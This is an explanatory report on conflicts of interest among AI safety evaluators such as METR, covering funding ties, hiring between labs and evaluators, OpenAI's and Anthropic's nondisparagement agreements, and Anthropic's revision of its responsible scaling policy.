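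Joe Bak-Coleman is a researcher who has been mapping the funding of AI evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he asks how people would react if charities funded by investors in BP and Shell set up the organizations that inspected oil companies. He expects defenders to reply that the billionaire investors have given their shares to charity. He answers that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions, because the public has to be able to trust it. He applies METR's own test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all about a conflict of interest would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

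Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the United Nations had acknowledged conflicts of interest on an AI panel with close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

Public trust is a good reason to disclose these ties, whether or not they have changed any findings. Bak-Coleman documents who paid whom and who worked where, but doesn't identify a report that a donor softened. He says his point is partly about how independent the evaluators look.

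### Job offers and shared offices

Jobs affect researchers more personally than grants do, because the salary goes to the researcher who writes the report. According to METR's *Careers*, its base salaries are competitive with those at top AI developers. But it has no shares to offer, and shares in a fast-growing developer can be worth far more than a salary. An analyst at Northgate, the invented evaluator, may prefer a mild report if she hopes to work next year for the developer she is evaluating, even if her director is happy to publish a harsh one. Northgate's rules on fees and donations would not remove that incentive.

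*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) looks for such cases in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's 19-page standard for independent evaluations. The employment question in AEF-1 is whether anyone working on an evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. It doesn't cover a job that ended last month or one that starts next month. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. The table shows cases Bak-Coleman found.

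| Tie to a developer | Evaluation | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic | METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic | METR disclosed the talks, but correctly answered "No" to AEF-1's question |
| Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI for METR | METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI | His earlier job does not appear in the report's AEF-1 checklist |
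| Luke Hewitt had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its report on GPT-4o | A Transluce report on mental health that covered GPT-4o | AEF-1 does not ask about past consulting |
| Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025 | Goodfire's November 2026 pilot at OpenAI | AEF-1 requires disclosure if Anthropic still holds the stake |

The job talks are the most troubling of these, since the evaluator had a direct interest in pleasing Anthropic while assessing it. METR did tell readers more about them than the standard required. The assessment's main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Someone trying to please a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown would hardly have written that. Still, an assessment has many authors and involves many small judgments, and readers can't tell which judgments this evaluator made.

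Former employees are harder to judge. Cunningham may still have friends or shares at OpenAI, or may have left because he disliked what he saw there. He also knows things about how the company works that no outsider would think to ask about. Barring former employees from evaluations for four years would remove some bias, but also a good deal of expertise, which the field is short of. Requiring them to disclose their past jobs would have almost no drawbacks.

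People move between AI developers and safety organizations in both directions. Joe Benton, one of METR's newer researchers, came from Anthropic. Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers OpenAI fired, previously worked at Apollo. The evaluators are also connected to one another. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce. OpenAI's pilots include both METR and Transluce, so their agreement on a finding would be somewhat less reassuring than agreement between unconnected organizations.

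When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to work at Anthropic on the character and values it wants its Claude models to have, a reader of his announcement asked why he was comfortable accepting equity. The reader thought that, as a basic precaution, someone in such a job should not stand to lose a fortune if his own work suggested that further training or release was unsafe. Carlsmith had mentioned that he already owned shares that tended to rise with AI. The reader would have preferred him to sell those, but saw the new conflict as much more serious because employees can affect their own company's value far more than the whole market's.

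Nobody presents Carlsmith as an independent evaluator of Anthropic, and developers commonly pay their staff partly in shares. If only people who turned down equity could work on safety, the teams would be smaller and probably made up of people who were already wealthier. The objection to holding equity is stronger for anyone who could delay a release by withholding approval. Anthropic itself says that outside evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate.

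Organizations seldom write about friendships, and financial accounts don't record them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research center in Berkeley that also hosts some developers' staff. Constellation says in *All Employers*, a jobs site's directory of organizations, that more than 200 people from dozens of AI safety organizations use its workspace each week. They come from nonprofits, academia, industry and government. It also says that dozens of people from its programs have gone on to safety jobs at organizations including METR, Redwood Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

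An evaluator who eats lunch with a developer's engineers may hear about problems that are never formally documented, but may also find it harder to write that one of those engineers was careless. Nobody has measured either effect at Constellation.

### Gyges's case against METR, and a reply

Gyges's case that METR is no meaningful check on Anthropic rests mainly on these ties. Gyges argues that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. They also generally can't audit a client whose managers have that sort of history with the managers who control the accountants' careers.

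Gyges notes that METR thanked Karnofsky in some of its early work. METR has mostly cut its ties to Coefficient, but Gyges says that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a program that Coefficient had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that Coefficient gave RAND the money on the understanding that it would end up at METR, but admits to having no proof. If METR's $71 million includes the grant, the grant is about a seventh of the total.

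The other objection is that METR is too small. It has about 35 employees, and Gyges doubts that more than a small fraction of them evaluate models directly. Anthropic employs thousands, and Gyges concludes that METR could not even record what Anthropic was doing, let alone restrain it.

METR and the developers have only partly answered this kind of criticism. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that METR said it refuses developers' money. AI companies and safety officials said that the research community had always been small and close-knit, and that people from the developers were well suited to evaluating models. Curi also noted that Paul Christiano, who is married to one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack, had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that he joined after the investigation ended.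 By that account, his board membership did not overlap with the investigation, but the statement does not establish when he and OpenAI first discussed the seat.

A better reply is that METR has publicly criticized Anthropic. It called the company's evidence on automated research inadequate in May 2026, and told the company to run a larger survey with better questions and to look for earlier signs of danger. In November, METR contradicted Anthropic about the early warning threshold. It would be hard to explain why METR volunteered these findings if friendship and indirect funding had made it useless as a check. Gyges's evidence shows that METR's staff have opportunities and motives to go easy on Anthropic, but not that they did so in any particular report.

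The assessment of Anthropic's research speed is a weaker defense than it looks. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) highlighted a contrast with Amodei's public position that was embarrassing for him. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and investors might welcome the news that its models were improving twice as fast as before. Bass had already argued that METR and Anthropic both benefit when AI looks frightening. Because Bass expects METR to exaggerate the danger and Gyges expects it to understate it, one or the other could explain almost any report METR wrote. The criticism of Anthropic's evidence in May is a better test, because it made the company look careless without making its models look more impressive.

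Gyges is right that Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors overstated what METR could do. But it is unfair of Gyges to call METR complicit for failing to correct the record, because METR had already said publicly, more than once, that its work was not formal oversight.

METR can find a weakness with a small team. Its study of Anthropic's research speed took the equivalent of only two and a half people. But a team that small can study only a few questions. The new money will let METR hire, although many of the people best qualified for the work have friends, former colleagues or job offers at the companies they would evaluate.

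Gyges suggests that METR pay an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. METR could easily afford this. The reviewers could find out how many people on an Anthropic project had close friends at Anthropic, and whether METR had moved anyone off the project as a result. They couldn't tell whether friendship had softened METR's wording, but readers would at least know how many of the people writing about Anthropic had a reason to go easy on it.

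## Nondisparagement agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic

Some of the people who moved from OpenAI to safety organizations had promised never to criticize the company and not to tell anyone about the promise. OpenAI abandoned the practice in May 2024, after a journalist exposed it. Anthropic admitted soon afterwards that it had used similar agreements in narrower circumstances.

A nondisparagement agreement forbids criticizing a company, even when the criticism is based on true, public facts. Someone who has signed only a nondisclosure agreement can't reveal an unpublished test result but can still call a published test sloppy, while a nondisparagement agreement makes it unsafe to do either.

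### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

OpenAI's nondisparagement agreement became public on May 17, 2024, when Piper reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024) that she had seen it. It banned signers from criticizing OpenAI for life, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a violation. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake they had already earned in the company, which was often worth millions of dollars.

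Piper's second report, five days later, included the documents. A separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their equity. But in two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer and understand a long contract. When some employees objected to the threat to their equity, OpenAI warned that it might exclude them from tender offers, in which investors occasionally buy shares from staff. Because OpenAI was a private company, people excluded from these sales would have owned shares they couldn't sell.

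Companies often offer departing employees extra money for their silence, but employees who refused OpenAI's terms could have lost pay they had already earned. A California employment lawyer called the threat "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong forum post by aysja (2024), quotes the main clauses of OpenAI's agreement. Signers promised to avoid "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" made in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation, with no stated exception for true statements. They also accepted unlimited liability for "all damages OpenAI might incur" if they broke the agreement, so in theory one critical blog post could have ruined its writer financially.

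### Why secrecy made the promise more misleading

Suppose ten people leave a developer's safety team, and each, if free to talk, would have a 50% chance of speaking out if the team had found something dangerous. The chance that all ten would keep quiet about a danger is then about one in a thousand (0.5 to the tenth power), so their silence is strong evidence that the team found none. If all ten have signed a nondisparagement agreement and obey it, they will keep quiet whether or not the team found a danger, so their silence is not evidence either way.

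An open promise not to criticize a company deprives the public of information, but readers who know about the promise can disregard the signer's silence. A secret promise also gives people false confidence, because they will take the silence as strong evidence of safety.

The secrecy also protected the practice. Job applicants at OpenAI couldn't negotiate over a clause they had never heard of, and many employees didn't know what they would have to sign when they left. An evaluator that hired a former OpenAI employee to test OpenAI's models might never have learned that this person had promised not to criticize the company. But someone who refused to sign was free to reveal what OpenAI had asked for.

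### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's response

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign the nondisparagement agreement. By refusing, he expected to lose shares that he said made up about 85% of his family's wealth. He may not have been the first to refuse. aysja lists three other former employees who were not bound by the agreement, either because they hadn't signed it or because OpenAI had never offered it to them.

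Altman answered Piper's first report the next day. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and was already changing its exit documents. He apologized for the threat to equity and said he "did not know this was happening" but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. Kwon took the blame for the delay.

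The documents made these explanations harder to believe. Gizmodo noted that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk. Altman had signed incorporation documents from April 2023, and Kwon had signed the separation letter with the 60-day deadline. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed an exit agreement with the lifetime ban as recently as April 29, 2024.

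A signature doesn't prove that Altman had read the clause or knew how his staff were using it. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who by then worked for its rival Anthropic, declared in a 2025 court filing that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement", according to Fortune (2025). What Altman knew matters for judging him, but much less for judging the agreements, because they kept people quiet either way.

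Within a week of the first report, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not canceled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo therefore kept his shares. OpenAI also said it would remove the nondisparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release former employees from it, unless the company had also agreed not to disparage them.

### Whom OpenAI released

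At the end of May 2024, only five former employees had publicly confirmed that OpenAI had released them from their nondisparagement agreements, out of more than 500 who might have signed one. Some people suspected that OpenAI had released the minor figures and kept the important ones bound, but anyone still bound could not safely say that they were.

Piper thought this unlikely. In a reply to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, she wrote that she had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before the release, and that all of them had later told her OpenAI had freed them. If OpenAI had secretly left half its former staff bound, the chance of six randomly chosen people all being free would be less than 2%. Her contacts weren't a random sample, but a company that wanted to keep some people quiet would have been unlikely to release the ones who talked to reporters. She had also given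 former employees a way to contact her anonymously, and no one who was still bound had done so.

Piper found two gaps in the releases. People who had signed before 2019 didn't reliably get an email, though those she knew of could get a release by asking. And OpenAI had not released people whose agreements were mutual, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticize them. Piper put Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, in this group and thought it probably included the leaders of Anthropic who had come from OpenAI, so the exception may have covered some of the people who knew OpenAI best.

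The emails also left some legal doubt. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, had signed the original agreement when she left OpenAI, and she pointed out that it could be changed only in writing signed by both sides. OpenAI had only notified her by email. Suing anyone after such a public retreat would have badly hurt OpenAI's reputation, and Barnes thought that suing over reasonable safety criticism would be against its interests anyway. But a cautious person might still have preferred not to risk a lawsuit.

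One former employee, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, got an email that lifted the ban on criticism but not the duty to keep the agreement secret. The employee wanted to announce the release, but doing so would have revealed the agreement, so they waited until OpenAI gave permission. Others may have said nothing for the same reason, which makes the low number of public confirmations less suspicious.

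### Former staff at evaluators and in government

aysja was most worried about former OpenAI employees who now evaluated AI models or worked on policy. The post originally named people in senior positions at METR, Apollo Research, the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, and other organizations. It invited anyone who was free of the agreement to say so.

The idea came from "warrant canaries", statements on some companies' websites that the government has never secretly ordered them to hand over customers' data. If an order arrives, the company removes the statement, and customers can infer what happened. Former employees would similarly announce that they were free of nondisparagement agreements, and each announcement would make the silence of the others more noticeable.

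Chris Painter, now METR's president, replied that he had never owned OpenAI shares and had never, to his knowledge, been under a nondisparagement agreement with the company. Geoffrey Irving of the British institute and Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute for Public Service also said they had not signed one, and aysja removed all three names from the list. Charlotte Stix of Apollo and Paul Christiano, then at the American institute, remained on it, but this showed only that they had worked at OpenAI and had not publicly addressed the question. Piper guessed that if any of the people in policy and evaluation jobs whom aysja was asking about had ever been bound by such an agreement, OpenAI had released them.

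The clearest case is that of Barnes, who had already promised not to disparage OpenAI when her team tested GPT-4 in 2023. The agreement also forbade her to tell readers about it. She says that she had assumed it allowed reasonable, factual criticism, and that fear of a financial penalty never affected her decisions. She sold all her OpenAI shares in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work. She would have sold them sooner, but she needed OpenAI's cooperation, and the company allowed sales only occasionally and did not let her donate the shares or give them to another employee.

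Jacob Hilton, another former employee who had been under the agreement, thought the post exaggerated the agreement's effect on outside organizations. aysja had interpreted a ban on "interfering" with OpenAI's business relationships as covering almost anything that might make the company less valuable, including support for regulation. Hilton thought the ban was meant to stop people from stealing those relationships. He also argued that most of these jobs didn't involve publicly disparaging companies, and that evaluators and officials already had a reason to avoid it, since they didn't want to look partisan. He still considered the agreements highly inappropriate.

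Hilton is probably right about the ban on interference, but the ban on disparagement could have affected evaluations too. As another commenter pointed out, a report that rated OpenAI's models much lower than a competitor's might have counted as disparaging. An evaluator who had signed the agreement could write such a report honestly and still worry about breaching it. Readers who later learned about the agreement would also wonder whether the evaluator had softened the report, even if it was honest.

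### Anthropic's severance agreements

In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had also used nondisparagement agreements. He said that, based on private information, he was confident the company had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticize it and never to reveal the promise. He did not accuse Anthropic of threatening vested equity.

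Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the company had included nondisparagement terms by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said it had been removing them since June 1 because their routine use conflicted with its mission. Anyone who had signed such terms was free to say so, and Anthropic would not enforce them against someone who raised safety concerns. He also said that Anthropic had never tied such an agreement to vested equity.

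McCandlish regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka objected that the ones he knew of clearly forbade it, and a former employee who had left in 2022 confirmed that theirs had been explicit. McCandlish then said Anthropic wasn't denying that it had offered secret agreements. Anthropic later released that former employee completely, but did not make clear whether it would still enforce other people's agreements against criticism unrelated to safety.

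One commenter, a startup founder, had received severance templates from an investor and a law firm, and both contained these clauses. Companies usually offer severance to people they have fired or laid off, some of whom are angry. An employer often can't answer their complaints without revealing private information about them or their colleagues. A former employee who turns down severance usually loses only weeks' or months' pay. These are fair arguments for a short agreement not to discuss a dismissal, but they don't explain why an AI developer would need a secret promise that also covers its safety practices.

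Anthropic behaved much better than OpenAI. It began changing its agreements two weeks after the Vox story, but it did not tell the public until about a month later, after Habryka had raised the matter.

### The right to warn

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signers included Kokotajlo, Hilton and six people who signed anonymously. In a New York Times report quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, members of the group said OpenAI had used hardball tactics, including its nondisparagement agreements, to keep workers from voicing concerns.

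The letter asked developers to accept four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or retaliate by withholding vested equity.
2. They would create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. They would let current and former staff discuss risks openly, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
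4. They would not punish people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

Developers have made the most progress on the first principle, but they had not fully met it in late 2026. Some Google DeepMind employees in London still had contracts that barred them from criticizing Google even after leaving, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). Google said that it did not enforce the restriction against former employees and had changed the terms for new employees. According to Jornal 24 Horas' *Funcionários do Google querem ‘revelar a verdade sobre a IA’* (2026), the ban in new contracts ends when the employee leaves, and dozens of staff had recently discussed the issue on an internal platform.

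Current employees wanted Google to remove the ban from the old contracts too. "If it’s not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people," one said, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Google may simply not have updated the old contracts yet. But it could easily give its employees certainty by amending them, and a promise not to enforce a clause is easier to reverse than a signed amendment.

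| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the ban appeared | Exit agreements | Severance agreements and some contracts outside the US | Some London employment contracts |
| What refusing put at risk | Vested equity | Severance pay, or presumably the job | Presumably the job |
| Did people have to keep it secret? | Yes | In at least some cases | Not reported |
| What changed | Release of former staff from May 2024, except from mutual agreements | Removal of the terms from June 2024 | New contracts only, as of November 2026 |

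Anthropic partly met the letter's second principle. By mid-2024 it had an anonymous line for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling more dangerous models. An outside company ran the platform, but the reports went to McCandlish, who was in charge of the policy. Someone who didn't trust him could send a report to the board instead, where Daniela Amodei, the sister of Anthropic's chief executive, would handle it. An Anthropic employee said he would suggest adding another director. The letter had also asked for a way to report to regulators and an outside safety organization, which Anthropic's line did not provide.

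The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept because an employee may wrongly conclude that the other channels have failed, and a published secret can't be taken back. None of the three companies appears to have accepted it. After OpenAI fired three safety researchers in 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quoted a policy lawyer who said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organizations and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

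### How much silence the contracts explain

The best evidence that OpenAI's agreements silenced people is how long they stayed secret. Kwon said the threat to equity had existed since 2019, and aysja traced the agreements back to at least 2017. Hundreds of people may have signed them, but the public didn't learn of them until 2024. It's harder to tell what criticism of OpenAI they prevented, because we can't distinguish people who were afraid to speak from those who would have stayed quiet anyway.

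OpenAI's retreat provides a rough test of whether the ban was the main thing holding people back. If it was, many of them should have spoken out once it was gone. In April 2025 twelve former employees, about 2% of the 500 people who might have signed, asked a court to accept a brief accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding mission, according to Fortune. Others criticized OpenAI elsewhere, so the brief understates the change, but large numbers did not come forward. Hilton had predicted this, because he thought that most people didn't want to disparage a former employer or associate themselves with a controversy, and that some still worried about retaliation.

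Barnes thought other pressures mattered more than the nondisparagement clause. She put confidentiality agreements first, because they forbid any criticism based on what someone saw inside a company. She put developers' informal power second, since they can become less willing to collaborate on research or make life harder for a critic's colleagues. She also said many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners. Barnes has an interest in saying that the agreement didn't affect her own work, but she had little to gain from admitting that she and others had felt unable to share honest criticism beyond a few trusted people.

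These other pressures also affect organizations that have never signed a nondisparagement agreement. OpenAI told Barnes in 2024 that it would release her from the ban. Two years later, METR still left unflattering claims out of its Frontier Risk Report because it needed good relations with companies.

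## How safety organizations wrote the standards developers are judged by

METR reviews AI developers partly against a standard it helped invent. In September 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals, it proposed that each developer publish a responsible scaling policy. Such a policy sets out which dangerous abilities the developer's safeguards can handle and what the developer will do if a model exceeds those limits. Anthropic had published the first one a week earlier and credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that inspired it. By early 2026 another 11 companies had followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), and rules in California, New York and the European Union had built on these policies.

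METR published a list of the policies in February 2025 and an updated study of their common elements that December, and it has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. People who design a rule usually want it to succeed, so METR has a stake in the standard apart from any interest in access.

### From a dangerous ability to a pause

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explains the idea with an example about biological weapons. The developer chooses a capability threshold, such as a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work. It tests its models often enough to catch one reaching the threshold, and decides in advance which safeguards such a model would need. In this example, users must be unable to get the model's help with a weapon, and security must be strong enough to stop anyone from stealing the weights and running the model without restrictions.

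If a model reaches the threshold without a needed safeguard, the developer stops deployment or further development, depending on which safeguard is missing. If users could still get help with a weapon, it doesn't deploy the model, even to its own staff. If thieves could steal the model's weights, it secures the weights as well as it can and develops no more models with that ability until its security improves. For the most extreme abilities, METR suggested that a developer might commit to an indefinite pause.

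METR also suggested an escape clause for cases where the world might become more dangerous if a cautious developer paused while reckless ones raced ahead. The cautious developer could continue if it had first tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would also have to tell its staff, its board and governments that its own work was no longer safe.

### The dispute of October 2023

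Paul Christiano, whom METR credited with much of the thinking behind responsible scaling policies, was their most optimistic supporter. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) estimated that a very good policy, implemented effectively, could reduce risk perhaps tenfold. He expected strong signs of dangerous abilities to appear before a catastrophe, which would give developers time to improve their safeguards or pause. One reader called the tenfold figure "wild" because so much depended on how hard the underlying problem turned out to be.

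Christiano wrote that a long, enforced global pause that also covered some computing hardware would reduce risk significantly more than these policies, but that it was unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, had helped METR with the proposal's framing and language. He wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause now. In *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023), he worried that not campaigning for a pause "could be confused with opposition to outcomes I actually support." He also disclosed that his marriage to Daniela Amodei gave him a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

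The critics thought this confusion was already happening. Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, called his reply *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. He and staff at Conjecture, an AI company in London, thought the rules were weak and their name was reassuring. "Responsible scaling" suggests that a developer can responsibly keep building more powerful models, which was the point in dispute. *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a later summary of the debate, lists the objections that the policies relieved pressure for regulation, shifted the burden of proof onto people worried about safety, and were a promissory note rather than an actual policy.

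METR revised its text within a month in response to these objections. In the original, quoted in *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, METR called the policies one of the most promising ways to reduce the risk of catastrophe and said it wanted to help developers adopt policies that "aren't unduly burdensome and don't prevent development when it's safe." On October 26, METR replaced this passage with one saying it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. It explained that readers had worried the original would be taken to mean the opposite. The new wording told the public more about what METR's staff believed but would have appealed less to a developer.

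### Whether the need for agreement weakened the standard

A voluntary standard has no effect unless developers accept it, which is a good argument for moderate standards. Suppose five developers pose equal risks. If a strict standard halves the risk from each developer that follows it, but only one accepts it, the total risk falls by 10%. If a milder standard cuts the risk from each developer by a fifth and all five accept it, the total falls by 20%.

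In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) described his approach as getting the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". In 2023, he assumed that companies knew better than he did what was achievable and would push back on anything that wasn't.

But the need for developers' agreement did not keep tough demands out of the policies. Anthropic's policy implied that it would eventually protect its model weights from government-backed hackers. Oliver Habryka says he repeatedly told Anthropic employees that this was unachievable, and that they dismissed him as unqualified. A developer gives up little by making a very demanding promise if the promise isn't due for years and the developer can change it before then. The need for Anthropic's consent had less effect on what the policy demanded than on whether anyone could enforce it. Anthropic always kept the right to revise the policy,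 and no outside body could make it pause.

Developers' consent also affected what became law. Karnofsky found that governments were much more willing to require practices developers already followed than ones nobody had tried. For example, developers were already publishing safety frameworks, and several governments now require this. By his account, no government had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain conditions. If lawmakers copy only what developers already do, developers can keep a safeguard out of the law by not adopting it.

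### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Developers' commitments had begun to look unreliable well before 2026. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025) noted that Google DeepMind had released its flagship model weeks before publishing any safety report on it, and that OpenAI had reportedly cut its safety testing from months to days. Anthropic's escape clause had also become broader. According to Williams and Freund, the first version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second covered any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

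On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The table shows the main changes that Williams and Freund describe.

| | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic pauses, unless it uses the escape clause | No commitment to pause |
| Security against government-backed theft | Anthropic's own commitment at higher capability levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
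| Models that could automate an entry-level researcher's work | Anthropic makes a case that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No such commitment |
| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Still required, whatever competitors do |
| Public reporting | Mainly reports on individual models | A Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of nonbinding goals |

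Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its tests had not shown clearly when a model crossed a threshold, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and no company could meet the highest requirements alone. The biological threshold was the clearest example of the first. Anthropic had introduced stricter protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The designers had imagined a threshold that would alarm governments when a model crossed it, but Anthropic found a wide range in which it could not prove that a model was either safe or dangerous.

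Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, led the rewriting and gave another reason for it. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the highest thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, at enormous cost. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", although he didn't think the company had made any unreasonable judgments. He expected honest reports to be easier to write once an alarming conclusion no longer required a pause.

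This probably makes outside evaluators' work easier too, since a developer has less reason to fear a finding that can only embarrass it. But such a finding also accomplishes less. When METR wrote in November that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, Anthropic was not committed to pausing anything in response.

Version 3.0 requires outside review of a Risk Report only if a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report, though Anthropic has arranged some reviews voluntarily. Karnofsky explained this caution by saying that a reviewer with inside knowledge and public credibility could criticize Anthropic unreasonably, leaving it "relatively little recourse". He also doubted that Anthropic could easily find impartial reviewers, because its employees have many friends in AI safety and could become major donors to the nonprofits best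 suited to review its reports.

### Who called it a broken promise

Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on whether you judge by the policy's text or by what its employees said about it. The text allowed revisions. But when a critic complained in 2023 that it was unclear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Odysseus's crew bound him to the mast. In 2026 Hubinger said he had only been describing where the policy's lines were, not promising that they would never move. Karnofsky accepted that people had easily got the impression of a binding commitment and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

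Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reported that METR's Chris Painter liked the emphasis on transparent risk reports and public roadmaps but warned that the more flexible policy could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises without any single moment that sets off an alarm. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, said their first reaction was "rather negative" but became more positive after they studied the details. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering more transparency in return. Apollo Research and Coefficient Giving do not seem to have taken a prominent public position. Criticizing the change would have required Coefficient to criticize its own former leader.

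Independent writers were blunter. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had "importantly broke[n] promises" that people had relied on, while thanking it for admitting this in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, said he would feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy. Ruben Bloom recalled that in 2022 Anthropic employees had reassured him that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. When that assurance failed, he said, they pointed to the scaling policy, and now "that too has caved." The organizers of a public statement against Anthropic were still citing the policy change in November.

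These critics may have agreed with METR about what Anthropic should do. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thought a company that breaks its promises should be held to account. He criticized what Anthropic had already done, while Painter criticized where the new policy might lead.

METR's need for access could explain the milder wording. Within thirty days of the change, METR published reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report and monitoring, and both reviews required the company's cooperation. Habryka and Mowshowitz didn't need access to Anthropic's systems for what they wrote.

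There are other explanations, however. Painter had worked on the 2023 proposal, which included an escape clause, so he had less reason than most to feel deceived when Anthropic didn't pause unilaterally. METR also prefers a flat tone. In the discussion of Karnofsky's post, Barnes said the strategy was to "be boring and neutral and straightforward, aim to explain not persuade".

Habryka argued that the focus on conditional commitments had been a "huge waste of resources" because it drew talented people into evaluation who could have worked directly on persuading governments to slow AI down. Karnofsky replied that interest in evaluations predated the scaling policies, and that direct attempts to slow AI had not made much progress either. Both have a point. The critics of 2023 were right that the promise to pause would not hold, but the policies did lead to transparency laws and, according to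 Anthropic, to stronger protection against biological misuse.

### Drafts, praise and comparisons

Smaller customs also affect what evaluators say, such as showing a developer the draft of a report. The developer can then argue about emphasis before publication, while its critics see only the finished report.

Another custom is to praise a developer for doing better than before or better than its rivals. People with no need for access do this too. In August, Mowshowitz (2026) admitted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that his initial skepticism about the reports had been wrong, and he praised Anthropic for revealing alarming information it could have withheld. If openness brings a company nothing but criticism, other companies will be less open. But he also noticed that Anthropic had reworded its risk thresholds, and he expected that if a model crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way, its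 developer would change the threshold or find another way around it.

Karnofsky also asked people to judge a revised policy on its merits, without presuming that a looser commitment was a worse one. That would make it easier for companies to admit mistakes, but it would also make commitments easier to break, and therefore less useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on them.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 29, 2026) recommends that evaluators' reports state what claim a test is meant to support and how the evaluator checked for distortions. Much of the advice concerns the harness, the software through which a model uses tools and keeps track of a long task. The playbook advises evaluators who want to know the worst a model can do to use the strongest credible harness and to disclose if the model was still improving when the test ended. In one set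 of British government tests of hacking ability, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

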